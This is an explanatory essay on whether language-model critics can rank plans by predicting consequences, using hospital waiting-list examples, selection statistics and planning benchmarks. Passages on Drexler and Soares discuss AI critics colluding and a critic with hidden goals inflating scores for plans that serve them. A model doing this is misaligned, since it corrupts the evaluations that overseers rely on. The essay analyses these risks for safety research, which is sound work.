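# Can language-model critics judge plans by predicting their consequences?

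## What a plan critic is asked to predict

A plan critic is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that reads candidate plans or actions and scores them before anyone carries them out. Several proposals for using advanced AI safely depend on such critics. In these proposals, some models draft plans, others judge them, and people act on the plans that score well. Whether this works depends partly on whether the scores reflect what the plans would actually do. It also depends on whether several critics catch one another's mistakes, which is uncertain when they have all learned from much the same text.

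Suppose a hospital trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) has a long waiting list for planned operations and money for one of three proposals. The first would bring in outside experts to keep the operating theatres running without gaps. The second would have specialists screen referrals from family doctors. The third would set a maximum wait and penalize departments that miss it. To rank the proposals, a critic has to estimate how many patients would join the list over the next year under each one, how many would be treated, and how many would leave the list for other reasons. It also has to estimate these numbers for the same year if the trust did nothing new.

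The critic has little published research to draw on. Cochrane's *Effects of interventions to reduce waiting times for non-urgent health procedures* found eight eligible studies, three of them randomised trials, but they were too different to pool. A broader review, *Global strategies to reduce elective surgery waiting times for sustainable health outcomes*, attributes the largest reductions to referral management, patient prioritisation and preventing cancellations. It rates waiting-time targets and better time management around surgery as less effective. Based on both reviews, a critic would lean towards screening referrals, but without much confidence.

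### Four tasks called evaluation

"Evaluate this proposal" can mean at least four things. A critic can check the text against rules, such as whether the plan fits the budget and names someone responsible. It can judge how well the proposal reads. It can predict the outcome, meaning what happens after the trust carries out the plan, whatever caused it. Or it can predict the effect the trust is paying for, which is the difference between what happens with the plan and what would have happened without it.

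England has tried something close to the first proposal. Under the Further Faster 20 programme, the government sent expert teams to 20 trusts in areas with high economic inactivity. In January 2026 the UK government's *Waiting lists cut 3 times faster in highest joblessness areas* reported that waiting lists there had fallen by 4.2% in a year, against 1.4% nationally, and credited the teams. A critic that had forecast "lists at these trusts will fall about three times as fast" would have been right about the outcome.

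According to Healthcare Management's *Think tank*, the Health Foundation, a think tank, then confirmed the faster fall but found no evidence that the programme had caused it. For every 100 cases on the list at the start, the trusts with expert teams added 257.1 over the year, completed 223.1 and removed 39.7 for other reasons. The remaining trusts added 276.6, completed 236.2 and removed 41.7. The trusts with expert teams therefore treated fewer patients relative to their lists, and their treatment numbers grew by only 0.3%, against 3.7% elsewhere. Their lists shrank mainly because fewer new patients arrived. The programme may have reduced unnecessary demand, which was one of its aims, or patients may have found it harder to see a specialist. Unreported removals, which can include missed first appointments and data errors, also rose by 26.9% at these trusts while falling elsewhere. Nationally,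 too, a shrinking list is weak evidence of more treatment. The Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* counted only 0.86 completed cases for each new referral in a month when the list had been level or falling.

A critic could therefore find that the expert-team plan follows the rules, rightly judge it well written, and predict the outcome correctly, without establishing whether the teams achieve anything.

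Within a single hospital, all three proposals are compared with the same year without a new plan, so subtracting that baseline doesn't change their order. A critic that knew the exact outcome under each plan would therefore rank the effects correctly. But forecasts are never exact, and effects are often small compared with what would have happened anyway. Suppose the list would shrink by 4% with no plan, and by 5.0%, 4.5% and 4.2% under the three proposals. Forecasts of 4.4%, 4.6% and 4.8% would look excellent, each within 0.6 points of the truth, but would rank the plans in reverse order.

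The other problem is that the forecasts draw on past records of hospitals that chose a plan, and those hospitals differ from the ones that did not. Statisticians write the probability of a result among hospitals that chose the plan as P(result | plan). Deciding whether to adopt the plan requires P(result | do(plan)), the probability of the result when someone imposes the plan whatever the hospital is like. Even if a model's training text includes a great deal about expert teams, most of it is about the first probability.

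### Why the open agency model needs critics

Critics have a central role in Eric Drexler's 2023 open agency model. Generative models produce many different plans on request, and "diverse, independent" mechanisms for comparison and evaluation help to select among them. Drexler spelled out in *Role Architectures* that people make the choice, informed by AI systems. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, with budgets and schedules, while separate monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. Drexler contrasted this model with the older picture of a single AI agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and acts on them.

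Most of the plans are discarded, so the result depends heavily on how well the critics sort them. If the critics' scores are unrelated to the plans' effects, picking the best-scoring plan out of a hundred is no better than picking one at random. Drexler's *Role Architectures* calls for limited stakes on any one proposal or evaluation, so that models that occasionally make serious mistakes remain usable. This suits a referral scheme, which a trust can try in one clinic for a month, better than it suits his own example of building a factory, where some of the expensive decisions come early.

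Prediction alone is not enough, because the arrangement's safety comes from having several critics. Suppose three critics each miss one bad plan in ten. All three would miss the same plan only once in a thousand if their misses were independent, but once in ten if they always missed the same plans. Drexler's framework doesn't specify which systems fill the roles it describes, and *Role Architectures* allows that two similar roles may need only different prompts to a single model. Critics built that way would share the model's errors about hospitals, so their misses would not be independent.

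Drexler does argue for diversity, but chiefly as a defence against deliberate collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of an earlier technical report, he lists similarity of actors, "shared histories and objectives", among the conditions that help AI systems conspire. His remedies include limiting communication between systems and using critics with adversarial goals, any one of which might expose a plot. Most of these measures don't help when every critic makes the same honest mistake. Critics that learned from the same optimistic press releases will overrate expert teams even if they never communicate, and none will dissent. Researchers can measure how often real models err together.

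### Bengio's predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a different kind of critic, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own, explains the world and estimates how likely statements about it are to be true. It could, among other uses, serve as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit people have set. Some readers object that a system able to judge every action well is nearly an agent already, and just as hard to make safe.

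Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, wrote the guardrail down formally, and their version scores an effect. For a harm H in context c, it computes

logit P(H | c, do(release the answer)) − logit P(H | c, do(release nothing)),

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the difference reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. Say the harm has a 30% chance if the system releases its answer. Should the chance without the answer be 10%, the difference is 1.35; should it be 29%, the difference is only 0.05. The outcome forecast is the same 30% in both cases. The comparison matches one standard definition of harm, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes as the counterfactual account: a decision harms someone if she would have been better off had nobody taken it.

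Withholding an answer is usually a safe default, but taking no action may not be. A hospital that does nothing about its waiting list, for example, is not obviously being cautious. Bengio and colleagues note that, for actions, designers need some other conservative option to compare against. A critic that can only veto plans also can't choose among three acceptable ones. To do that, it needs to predict benefits as well as harms. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before, for example, an agent deploys a software patch.

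The 2026 paper's theorem concerns deception. The training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions, and the paper proves that, under further assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause a particular harm. The theorem doesn't cover errors from too little data or computing power, or deployments in which several predictors interact. It therefore leaves open whether a plan critic has learned enough to predict accurately, and whether the critics used alongside it have learned anything different.

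### Turning a plan into a score

A language model's basic output is a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's organisation LawZero, points out that these probabilities measure how likely some words are to follow others and don't directly measure whether a claim is true. To get a score, someone has to ask the model a question.

The simplest option is to ask the model to rate the plan from 1 to 10. The developer can use the number the model writes, or average the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, so that 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives 7.4. Ratings are easy to get but have no unit, so nobody can check a year later whether the expert teams deserved a 7. The developer also can't tell from the number which of the four tasks the model performed.

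In a pairwise choice, the language model is given two plans and picks the better one, preferably in both orders because a plan's position can affect the answer. The number of pairs grows quickly, from three for three plans to 190 for twenty. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to convert wins into scores, gives each plan a number s and sets the chance that plan A beats plan B at 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). These scores rank the plans but don't show whether the top plan is worth carrying out.

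A critic can instead forecast a numerical outcome, such as the percentage by which this trust's list will have fallen in twelve months if it brings in the team. The difference between this forecast and one that assumes no team is the estimated effect. Errors common to both forecasts cancel, but the remaining errors can easily be larger than the effect. The main advantage of a forecast is that someone can check it.

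The last method has the model write out a sequence of events, month by month, perhaps playing the surgeons and managers in turn. Many runs with different random draws give a spread of results. A simulation may reveal a problem that a numerical forecast alone would not show, such as theatre nurses quitting in the spring. But every early mistake affects the later events, and events that seem plausible in a story are not always likely to happen.

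### Measuring whether the scores are any good

Suppose five hospitals each submit a plan to a health ministry that can fund only one. For each plan, a critic predicts the percentage by which the hospital's waiting list would fall over one year if the ministry funded that plan. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hospital | Fall without plan | Fall with plan (outcome) | Effect | Critic's forecast of outcome |
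|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| E | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 (one falls as the other rises) to 1 (both rise together). The correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes is 0.96. Its square, R², is 0.93, which is the share of variation that forecasts and outcomes have in common. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of values, and it is exactly 1 here because the critic put the five outcomes in the right order. Calibration is how well stated predictions match average results. Events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time, and forecast falls should match actual falls on average, as they do here, where both average 8. Doubling every forecast would not change the other three statistics,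 but the critic would be badly calibrated, with an average forecast of 16 against an average fall of 8.

The critic forecasts very well by any of these measures, but its forecasts are negatively correlated with the real effects (correlation −0.90, Spearman correlation −0.9). The R² of 0.82 looks respectable only because squaring removes the minus sign. The hospitals whose lists were falling fastest had the least to gain, so a ministry that followed the critic would fund hospital E, where the plan does nothing. The ministry needs ranking skill, which is how closely the critic's order of plans matches the order of their real effects.

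### What evidence could settle it

Nobody can observe the same hospital over the same year both with and without a plan, so every test of a critic needs another way to establish the plan's effect. In planning puzzles and simulated environments, a computer can run each plan from an identical start and measure its effects exactly, but these worlds are much simpler than a hospital. Randomised experiments assign treatment by chance and compare group averages, so checking a model's predictions against experiments that finish after the predictions are made directly tests whether it can predict effects. However, most such experiments compare one intervention with none, and few compare rival plans for the same place. Machine-learning experiments are convenient because researchers can run several competing ideas on the same task and see which performs best.

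Forecasting tournaments provide many questions about real events with dated, unambiguous answers. They mostly test predictions of what will happen, and a conditional question such as "what happens if the government does X?" can be scored only if the government does X. Records from practice, such as critics' reviews of actions that AI agents propose, are closest to the task of judging plans, but people seldom learn what the rejected options would have done. Shared error is easier to study because researchers can give several models the same questions and count how often they are wrong on the same ones.

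All of these tests can suffer from leakage, which occurs when the answers appear in a model's training data or search results. A model that has read the Health Foundation's analysis can "predict" the results of Further Faster 20 by recalling them, so its success would not show how it would judge the next team of experts.

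## How much predictive skill a good choice requires

No critic will rank plans perfectly, so a trust deciding whether to use one needs to know how much an imperfect critic helps. Under simple assumptions, the expected improvement over the average plan from choosing the critic's top-ranked plan is proportional to the correlation between the critic's predictions and the plans' real effects. If that correlation is 0.7, the improvement is on average 70% of what choosing the best plan would give.

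### From correlation to gain

Suppose a language model drafts 16 plans for shortening a waiting list. The plans' real effects and the critic's scores both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the correlation between them is r. We can measure each effect from the batch average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread. A plan at 0 is then average, and a plan at 1 is better than about 84% of such plans.

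If a plan's score is z standard deviations above the mean, its effect averages only r × z standard deviations above the mean, because part of any high score is luck. The highest of N random draws from a normal distribution averages m_N standard deviations above the mean, where m_N is 1.77 for 16 draws. The top-scoring plan's effect therefore averages r × m_N, which is r times the average of m_N for the best plan in the batch.

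Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) use this model to interpret their results in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, writing r as √R². The best of their five language models had a correlation of 0.70 and the worst 0.36. Choosing from 16 plans, a critic like the best one would on average pick a plan 0.70 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, and a critic like the worst would pick one 0.64 above. Regret, the value lost by not carrying out the best plan, would be 0.53 standard deviations for the better critic and 1.13 for the worse.

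These gains are measured relative to the average plan, not to doing nothing. If the average plan would shorten the list by 1 percentage point and the standard deviation is also 1 point, the weaker critic's choice shortens it by 1.64 points and the stronger critic's by 2.24. But if the average plan would lengthen the list by 1 point, the weaker critic's choice lengthens it by 0.36 points, so the trust would have been better off doing nothing.

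Drafting more plans has limited benefit because m_N grows slowly, from 2.51 for 100 plans to 3.24 for 1,000. The weaker critic would get 1.17 from 1,000 plans, less than the stronger critic gets from 16.

The r in the formula is the correlation among the plans actually competing, and it can be much lower than the correlation in a broad test. Suppose the critic scores 0.70 on a varied set of plans, and then someone gives it 16 polished drafts whose effects vary only half as much. If its errors are as large as before, r drops to 0.44 and the gain drops from 1.24 to 0.39 of the original standard deviations. Screening plans before the critic sees them has a similar effect. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of how evaluators' errors pass through committees and other selection procedures, calculates that two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.34 on all proposals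 would correlate at only 0.27 on the top tenth chosen by an equally reliable earlier review. He also cites a study of 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health in which the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 overall and fell to an estimated zero among the top-ranked applications. (That study ranked the applications by the same reviewers' scores, so it isn't a clean test.)

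### Converting pairwise accuracy

Many studies report how often a model picks the better of two options. For two plans drawn at random from the batch, the difference in effects and the difference in scores also have correlation r, and the critic picks correctly whenever the two differences have the same sign. The probability of this is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. Arbuzov uses the mirror image of this formula, 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, for how often two committees disagree when each accepts the better half of the same submissions.

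| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | R² | Average effect of the top-ranked of 16 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.24 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

A critic with only 62% accuracy still captures over a third of the available gain. Its R² is 0.13, which understates how useful it is. Spearman correlation is almost equal to r. Under these assumptions, it is 0.68 when r is 0.70 and 0.35 when r is 0.36.

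The conversion from accuracy to correlation requires randomly drawn pairs. Researchers often leave out nearly tied pairs because the "better" option may be better only by chance. Leaving them out raises the measured accuracy without any change in the critic, so 80% accuracy on such a test corresponds to a correlation below 0.81.

### The optimizer's curse

The top-ranked plan may be a good choice and still have a much smaller effect than its score. Suppose each score is the plan's real effect plus a random error, and the errors average zero, so the critic is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. If r is 0.70, the scores spread 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as widely as the effects. The top score among 16 plans then averages 1.43 × 1.77 = 2.53, but that plan's real effect averages 1.24. If r is 0.36, the top score averages 4.92 and the real effect averages 0.64.

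*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Picking the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high, so the decision-maker should expect disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased. If three plans are all worth exactly zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the plans' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes the discrepancy to a mistake in their simulation. With three plans whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the decision-maker picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen plan by an average of 0.54, whereas the original paper reported 0.22.

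The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate for the top-scoring plan too optimistic, but that plan can still be the right one to pick. Gelman is also concerned with later choices within a plan. Suppose a plan lets the trust choose after six months between weekend operating and a private contractor. A critic that values the plan by the higher of the two options' estimates will overvalue it, even before comparing it with other plans. The overestimate grows with the number of such choices a plan leaves open.

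The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average of plans of that type:

adjusted score = average + λ × (score − average),

where λ is the variance of real effects divided by the variance of real effects plus the variance of errors. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". In the example λ is 0.49, and 0.49 × 2.53 is 1.24, which is what the plan delivers. If the trust trusts every score equally, it multiplies them all by the same number and the order stays the same. The adjustment still matters for deciding whether to go ahead. If the plan's cost is equivalent to 2 standard deviations of benefit, the raw score of 2.53 recommends it and the adjusted score of 1.24 does not.

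Language models' numerical forecasts may already include some of this shrinkage. Bansal and colleagues found that the best model's predictions rose by only 0.61 for each unit of real change, and they concluded that it underestimates large changes. But perfectly shrunk predictions with the same R² of 0.49 would have a slope of only 0.49, so the model's predictions were still too spread out. Under the Gaussian model, the highest of 16 such predictions would average about 1.54, and the actual value would average 1.24. The winner's curse is therefore still present, but much milder than with raw scores.

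When some scores are noisier than others, shrinking can also change their order. Say the trust is comparing a referral scheme that many hospitals have tried with a new scheduling system that none has. The referral scheme scores 1.5 with an error of 1 standard deviation, so λ is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0.75. The scheduling system scores 4 with an error of 3, so λ is 0.1 and the adjusted score is 0.4. The raw scores favour the scheduling system by a wide margin, mostly because less is known about it, but the adjusted scores favour the referral scheme.

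Without the adjustment, poorly understood plans are chosen too often. Arbuzov compares ten estimates of the same value that differ only in their noise, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest estimate comes out highest 20.5% of the time and the most precise 0.85% of the time. He also cites a real example in which six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3%, four times their share of all schools, because small schools' averages vary more by chance.

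The correction is hard to apply. Asking the same critic to score a plan ten times shows how much its scores vary, but doesn't reveal an error it makes every time. Estimating λ therefore requires comparing past scores with measured effects, and the untried plans that need the most shrinking have the fewest such records.

### Errors that cancel

Comparing plans can be much easier than forecasting what will happen. Suppose a critic's forecasts of next year's waiting list have errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, mainly because nobody knows how bad the winter flu season will be. Two plans have effects that differ by 2 points. If the forecast errors for the two plans were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the critic would rank the plans correctly only 61% of the time. But a bad winter would raise the list under either plan. In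 general the standard deviation of the difference is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)),

where σ is the error of one forecast and ρ is the correlation between the errors for the two plans. With ρ = 0.98 it falls to 1 point, and the critic is right 98% of the time. It would look like a poor forecaster and be an excellent judge of these two plans.

A fixed pass mark loses this advantage. In one of Arbuzov's simulations, 100 candidates compete for ten places while the average quality of the pool drifts unnoticed. Taking the ten highest scores captures 96% of the quality an ideal selector would get, however far the pool drifts. A pass mark set in advance captures 64% to 85%, mostly because it leaves places empty, which the simulation counts as zero quality. A critic that approves every plan scoring above 7 has the same weakness. If an update raises its scores slightly, more plans pass even though none has improved.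 Bengio's guardrail also uses a fixed threshold, but it subtracts the risk of releasing nothing, which removes errors common to both risk estimates.

Cancellation works best when the candidates are variants of one idea, such as three ways of screening referrals. It works less well for plans that differ in kind. If the trust compares a referral scheme with a new surgical centre, the first forecast can go wrong because of how family doctors respond and the second because of building delays or a shortage of nurses. With ρ down to 0.5, the critic in the example ranks the two correctly only 66% of the time. It may also have a general preference for one kind of plan, perhaps because hospitals announce new buildings with more enthusiasm than new referral forms. Adding 2 points to every building project would leave the order of the building projects alone and still push all of them above the referral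 schemes. (Whether a second critic would have the same preference is a separate matter.)

### Long plans

Some plans work only if every step works. If such a plan has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Likewise, a critic that judges each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 36% chance of judging all 20 steps correctly.

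Small errors about each step also compound. A critic that estimates each step's chance of success at 97% instead of 95% will forecast a 54% chance of success for the 20-step plan, and one that estimates 93% will forecast 23%. The same error on every step doesn't cancel out when the critic compares plans of different lengths. A five-step plan whose steps each have an 85% chance of working has a 44% chance of success, against 36% for the 20-step plan. But a critic that is 2 percentage points too optimistic about every step in both plans will forecast 50% for the short plan and 54% for the long one, so it will choose the long one.

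The independence assumption is often too pessimistic. Steps can fail together for the same reason, such as a hiring freeze, and then the chance that they all succeed is higher than the product of their separate chances. People can also repair a failed step. If the trust notices and fixes half of the failures, the 20-step plan succeeds 60% of the time instead of 36%. The possibility of repair is a good argument for the incremental execution in Drexler's open agency model, because the critic then only has to forecast well up to the next point where the trust can change course, provided that nothing irreversible happens first.

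### Rare disasters

The Gaussian model assumes that very large effects are extremely rare, but whether some plans are worth carrying out depends on a rare event. Suppose a plan adds 300 operations a year by keeping the wards completely full, but carries a 2% chance of an infection outbreak that closes the operating theatres and leads to a net loss of 20,000 operations. The plan's expected effect is a loss of 106 operations, so a plan that reliably adds 100 is clearly better.

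If 30 hospitals tried the first plan for a year, there would be about a 55% chance that none of them had an outbreak. In that case, a critic that predicted 300 extra operations at each hospital would have a perfect record. If the outbreak risk were 0.5% instead of 2%, the expected gain would be 199 operations and the plan would be the better choice. The critic therefore has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and a high correlation on ordinary results is not evidence that it can. Someone choosing among many drafts may even favour risky ones, because cutting a safety margin often improves the usual result.

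### Whether a skilled critic is itself dangerous

One objection to using critics for safety is that judging ambitious plans takes the same predictive skill that makes an AI agent dangerous. A critic that can predict how regulators, competitors and the public would respond to a plan could also work out how to get around them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, made an early version of this argument in 2022. It was aimed at Drexler's older proposal to divide AI into separate services. Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, expected one of two results. Either the separate services lack "the heart of intelligence" and are irrelevant to hard problems, or one of them contains enough general intelligence that its builders face the whole problem of aligning it. (He wrote both sides of the exchange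 himself, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the people he was answering.)

The selection model supports part of this. Anyone who has a good critic and a program that drafts plans can make a planner by generating many drafts and keeping the one the critic rates highest. With a perfect critic, the chosen plan would be on average 3.24 standard deviations better than the mean draft if there were a thousand drafts, and about 4.9 if there were a million. The gains shrink quickly as drafts are added, so this planner can't produce plans far better than the ones the program usually drafts. Repeatedly revising the drafts to raise their scores could improve them further, but that has its own problems. With either method, most of the planner's ability comes from the critic.

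In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler accepts that a critic may have this ability. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and his framework allows arbitrarily capable models to fill any or all of the roles. On this view, a critic that could do much more in another role is still safe because it answers a limited question and other systems carry out the plan. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues more generally that a system can reason and plan very well without having goals of its own, since developers optimize current models to perform tasks, not to survive independently.

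Drexler's reply defeats the claim that dividing the work only helps if each part is weak. Soares's choice between irrelevant and dangerous also leaves out a large middle ground. A critic with a correlation of 0.36 forecasts poorly but still delivers a third of the possible gain, and for referral schemes it could probably reach that level from published evaluations without a deep model of human behaviour. The objection is much more convincing for plans with no precedent, which are also the plans for which people would most want help from advanced AI. Past results provide little evidence about these plans, errors are less likely to cancel, and a critic without a good model of the consequences may have a correlation close to zero.

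Even for those plans, the ability to predict consequences is dangerous only if someone uses it badly or the critic has goals of its own. Soares's argument also depends on the premise that systems this capable tend to end up with goals nobody intended. Drexler's distinction between roles can't rule that out, because restricting a model to the role of critic limits its outputs but doesn't change what it learned in training. A critic with its own goals could pursue them by giving high scores to plans that served them. Drexler relies on his defences against collusion to counter this. He argued in a comment that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment", but that protection disappears if one model fills every role.

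Another version of the objection applies even if the critic has no goals. A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the danger comes from the difficulty of the search itself, though people look for it in the AI that makes decisions. Powerful plans that achieve the stated goal without doing terrible harm are hard to specify, even for a system that only writes plans down. On a small scale, the plan that shortens a waiting list most might do so by making referrals nearly impossible to get. That plan would be just as bad if a different system carried it out. The trust is protected only if a critic predicts the harm or somebody notices it early. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans, which helps against hidden steps but helps less when the steps are clear and their consequences are not. His answer to this version therefore depends on the critics'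 skill at predicting harms, including the rare and unprecedented ones that are hardest to predict.

The separation of roles also lasts only as long as people maintain it. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions Drexler leaves underexplored. A company that has approved the critic's first choice 200 times in a row has an obvious reason to stop checking and let the top-ranked plan run automatically. Its planner, critic and executor would then act together as an agent, even if the company still thought of them as separate tools.

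## Tests on planning problems and simulated environments

In a formal planning problem, a computer can work out exactly what a plan would do, so researchers can check every verdict a critic gives. The problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it changes. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time, and it can pick up a block only if nothing sits on top of it. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal facts hold after the last action.

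### GPT-4 as its own critic

An influential negative result about critics comes from problems of this kind. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 propose a solution and then judge it. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it received its criticism and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second setup, a sound checker (a program that is never wrong about whether a solution is valid) judged the solutions instead.

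The tests covered 100 problems of each of four types. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The other two types were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle as Blocksworld, but with the actions and facts renamed so that the names don't help the model solve it.

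| Problem | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, names the first error | Sound checker, 15 fresh tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique helped in Blocksworld but hurt in the other domains tested, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. Given 500 proposed colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones. It was right 72% of the time, but a critic that rejected everything would have been right 76% of the time. Only 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted were correct (17%), compared with 24% of all 500.

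Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, proposed a measure that detects this problem. Their "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It is about −7 percentage points for GPT-4's colourings.

The last column of the table supports the general idea of drafting many plans and selecting one, though GPT-4 couldn't do the selecting itself. Most of the improvement remained when GPT-4 got no feedback and kept guessing until the checker accepted an answer.

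Part of the failure came from how researchers asked for the critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told models from October 2024 to look up each action's preconditions in turn, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. With no outside checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques. A perfect checker would have raised it to 91.5%.

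On a harder set with up to seven blocks, the same method reached 79.5%. Without the rules of the puzzle and the three-step instruction, it reached 64.0%. A prompt that only told the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it reached 57.5%, compared with 56% with no critique. So the critique helped mainly when the model predicted the consequences of each action in turn. On Mystery Blocksworld the method reached only 37.8%, but a perfect checker did no better, so the weak part was the planner.

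### Steering a search with an imperfect critic

A critic can also judge a plan while a model is still writing it. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate the critic, which the paper calls a discriminator, has to be for this to help. A language model wrote database queries and short programs for maths problems, and the critic was used in one of three ways. In re-ranking, the model writes five complete programs and the critic picks one. In iterative correction, the model revises its programs for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds a program one piece at a time, scores several possible continuations, and extends the partial program with the best score.

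Chen and colleagues used the known correct answers to build an artificial critic, then varied its accuracy by reversing its scores at chosen rates. Re-ranking improved steadily as the critic became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction up to 80% accuracy and overtook them only at about 90%. It was at least 10 to 20 times slower. Iterative correction stood out from re-ranking only when the critic was nearly perfect.

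A wrong verdict does more damage in a search because it determines what the model writes next. When a faulty partial program scored well, the search kept building on it and explored little else. Errors also compound, as they do in long plans. If errors are independent, a critic that is right 80% of the time gets five choices in a row right only 33% of the time, compared with 59% for one that is right 90% of the time. Searching longer doesn't reliably help either, because of the optimizer's curse.

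Real critics of the time were mostly not accurate enough. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the correct one about 76% of the time on the database tasks and 94% on maths. Showing GPT-3.5 the result of running each query raised its accuracy from 67% to 90% on the easier database set. Even with this improvement, tree search solved 66.0% of those problems, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking.

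The 90% figure may not hold for real critics. The artificial critic made random mistakes so large that a perfect program could get the lowest possible score, whereas a real critic probably errs most often between programs that look about equally good. For plans too, a mediocre critic should do much less harm when choosing among finished drafts than when steering the drafting, though the drafts still have to be decent. On the database tasks, all three methods beat taking the model's single most likely answer only once the critic reached about 80% accuracy.

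### What reasoning models have overtaken

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made the GPT-4 results out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new planning problems, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best of three specialised planning programs, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. A model with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step would fail on a plan that long more than 80% of the time.

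Models have improved just as much at checking. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems, were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, even on its low reasoning setting. When GPT-5 instead translated each plan into a formal model for a program to check, it was right in only 95.9% of the cases that got a verdict, because the translation could introduce errors. Stechly and colleagues' advice to leave verification to sound external programs still holds when the problem is already in formal language, but such a program may no longer help if a model has to do the translating.

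Language models can therefore now plan, and they can check plans in a small world with explicit rules. But the newer tests also show that finding a faulty step is an easy part of judging a plan. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into eight kinds of question. To test plan validation, it replaces one action in a valid plan with an impossible one and asks the model to find it. OpenAI's o1-mini did this 78% of the time.

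On the same questions, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, located the impossible action 93.1% of the time. It correctly listed everything a single action would change 76.2% of the time. When they asked it to name an action that could never become possible from the current state, it succeeded only 6.9% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first two abilities and hardly affected the third, which requires surveying everything that might happen instead of following one path. A plan critic needs that ability to notice that a plan leads to a dead end. (Huang and colleagues tested only open models, and the best proprietary ones may do better.)

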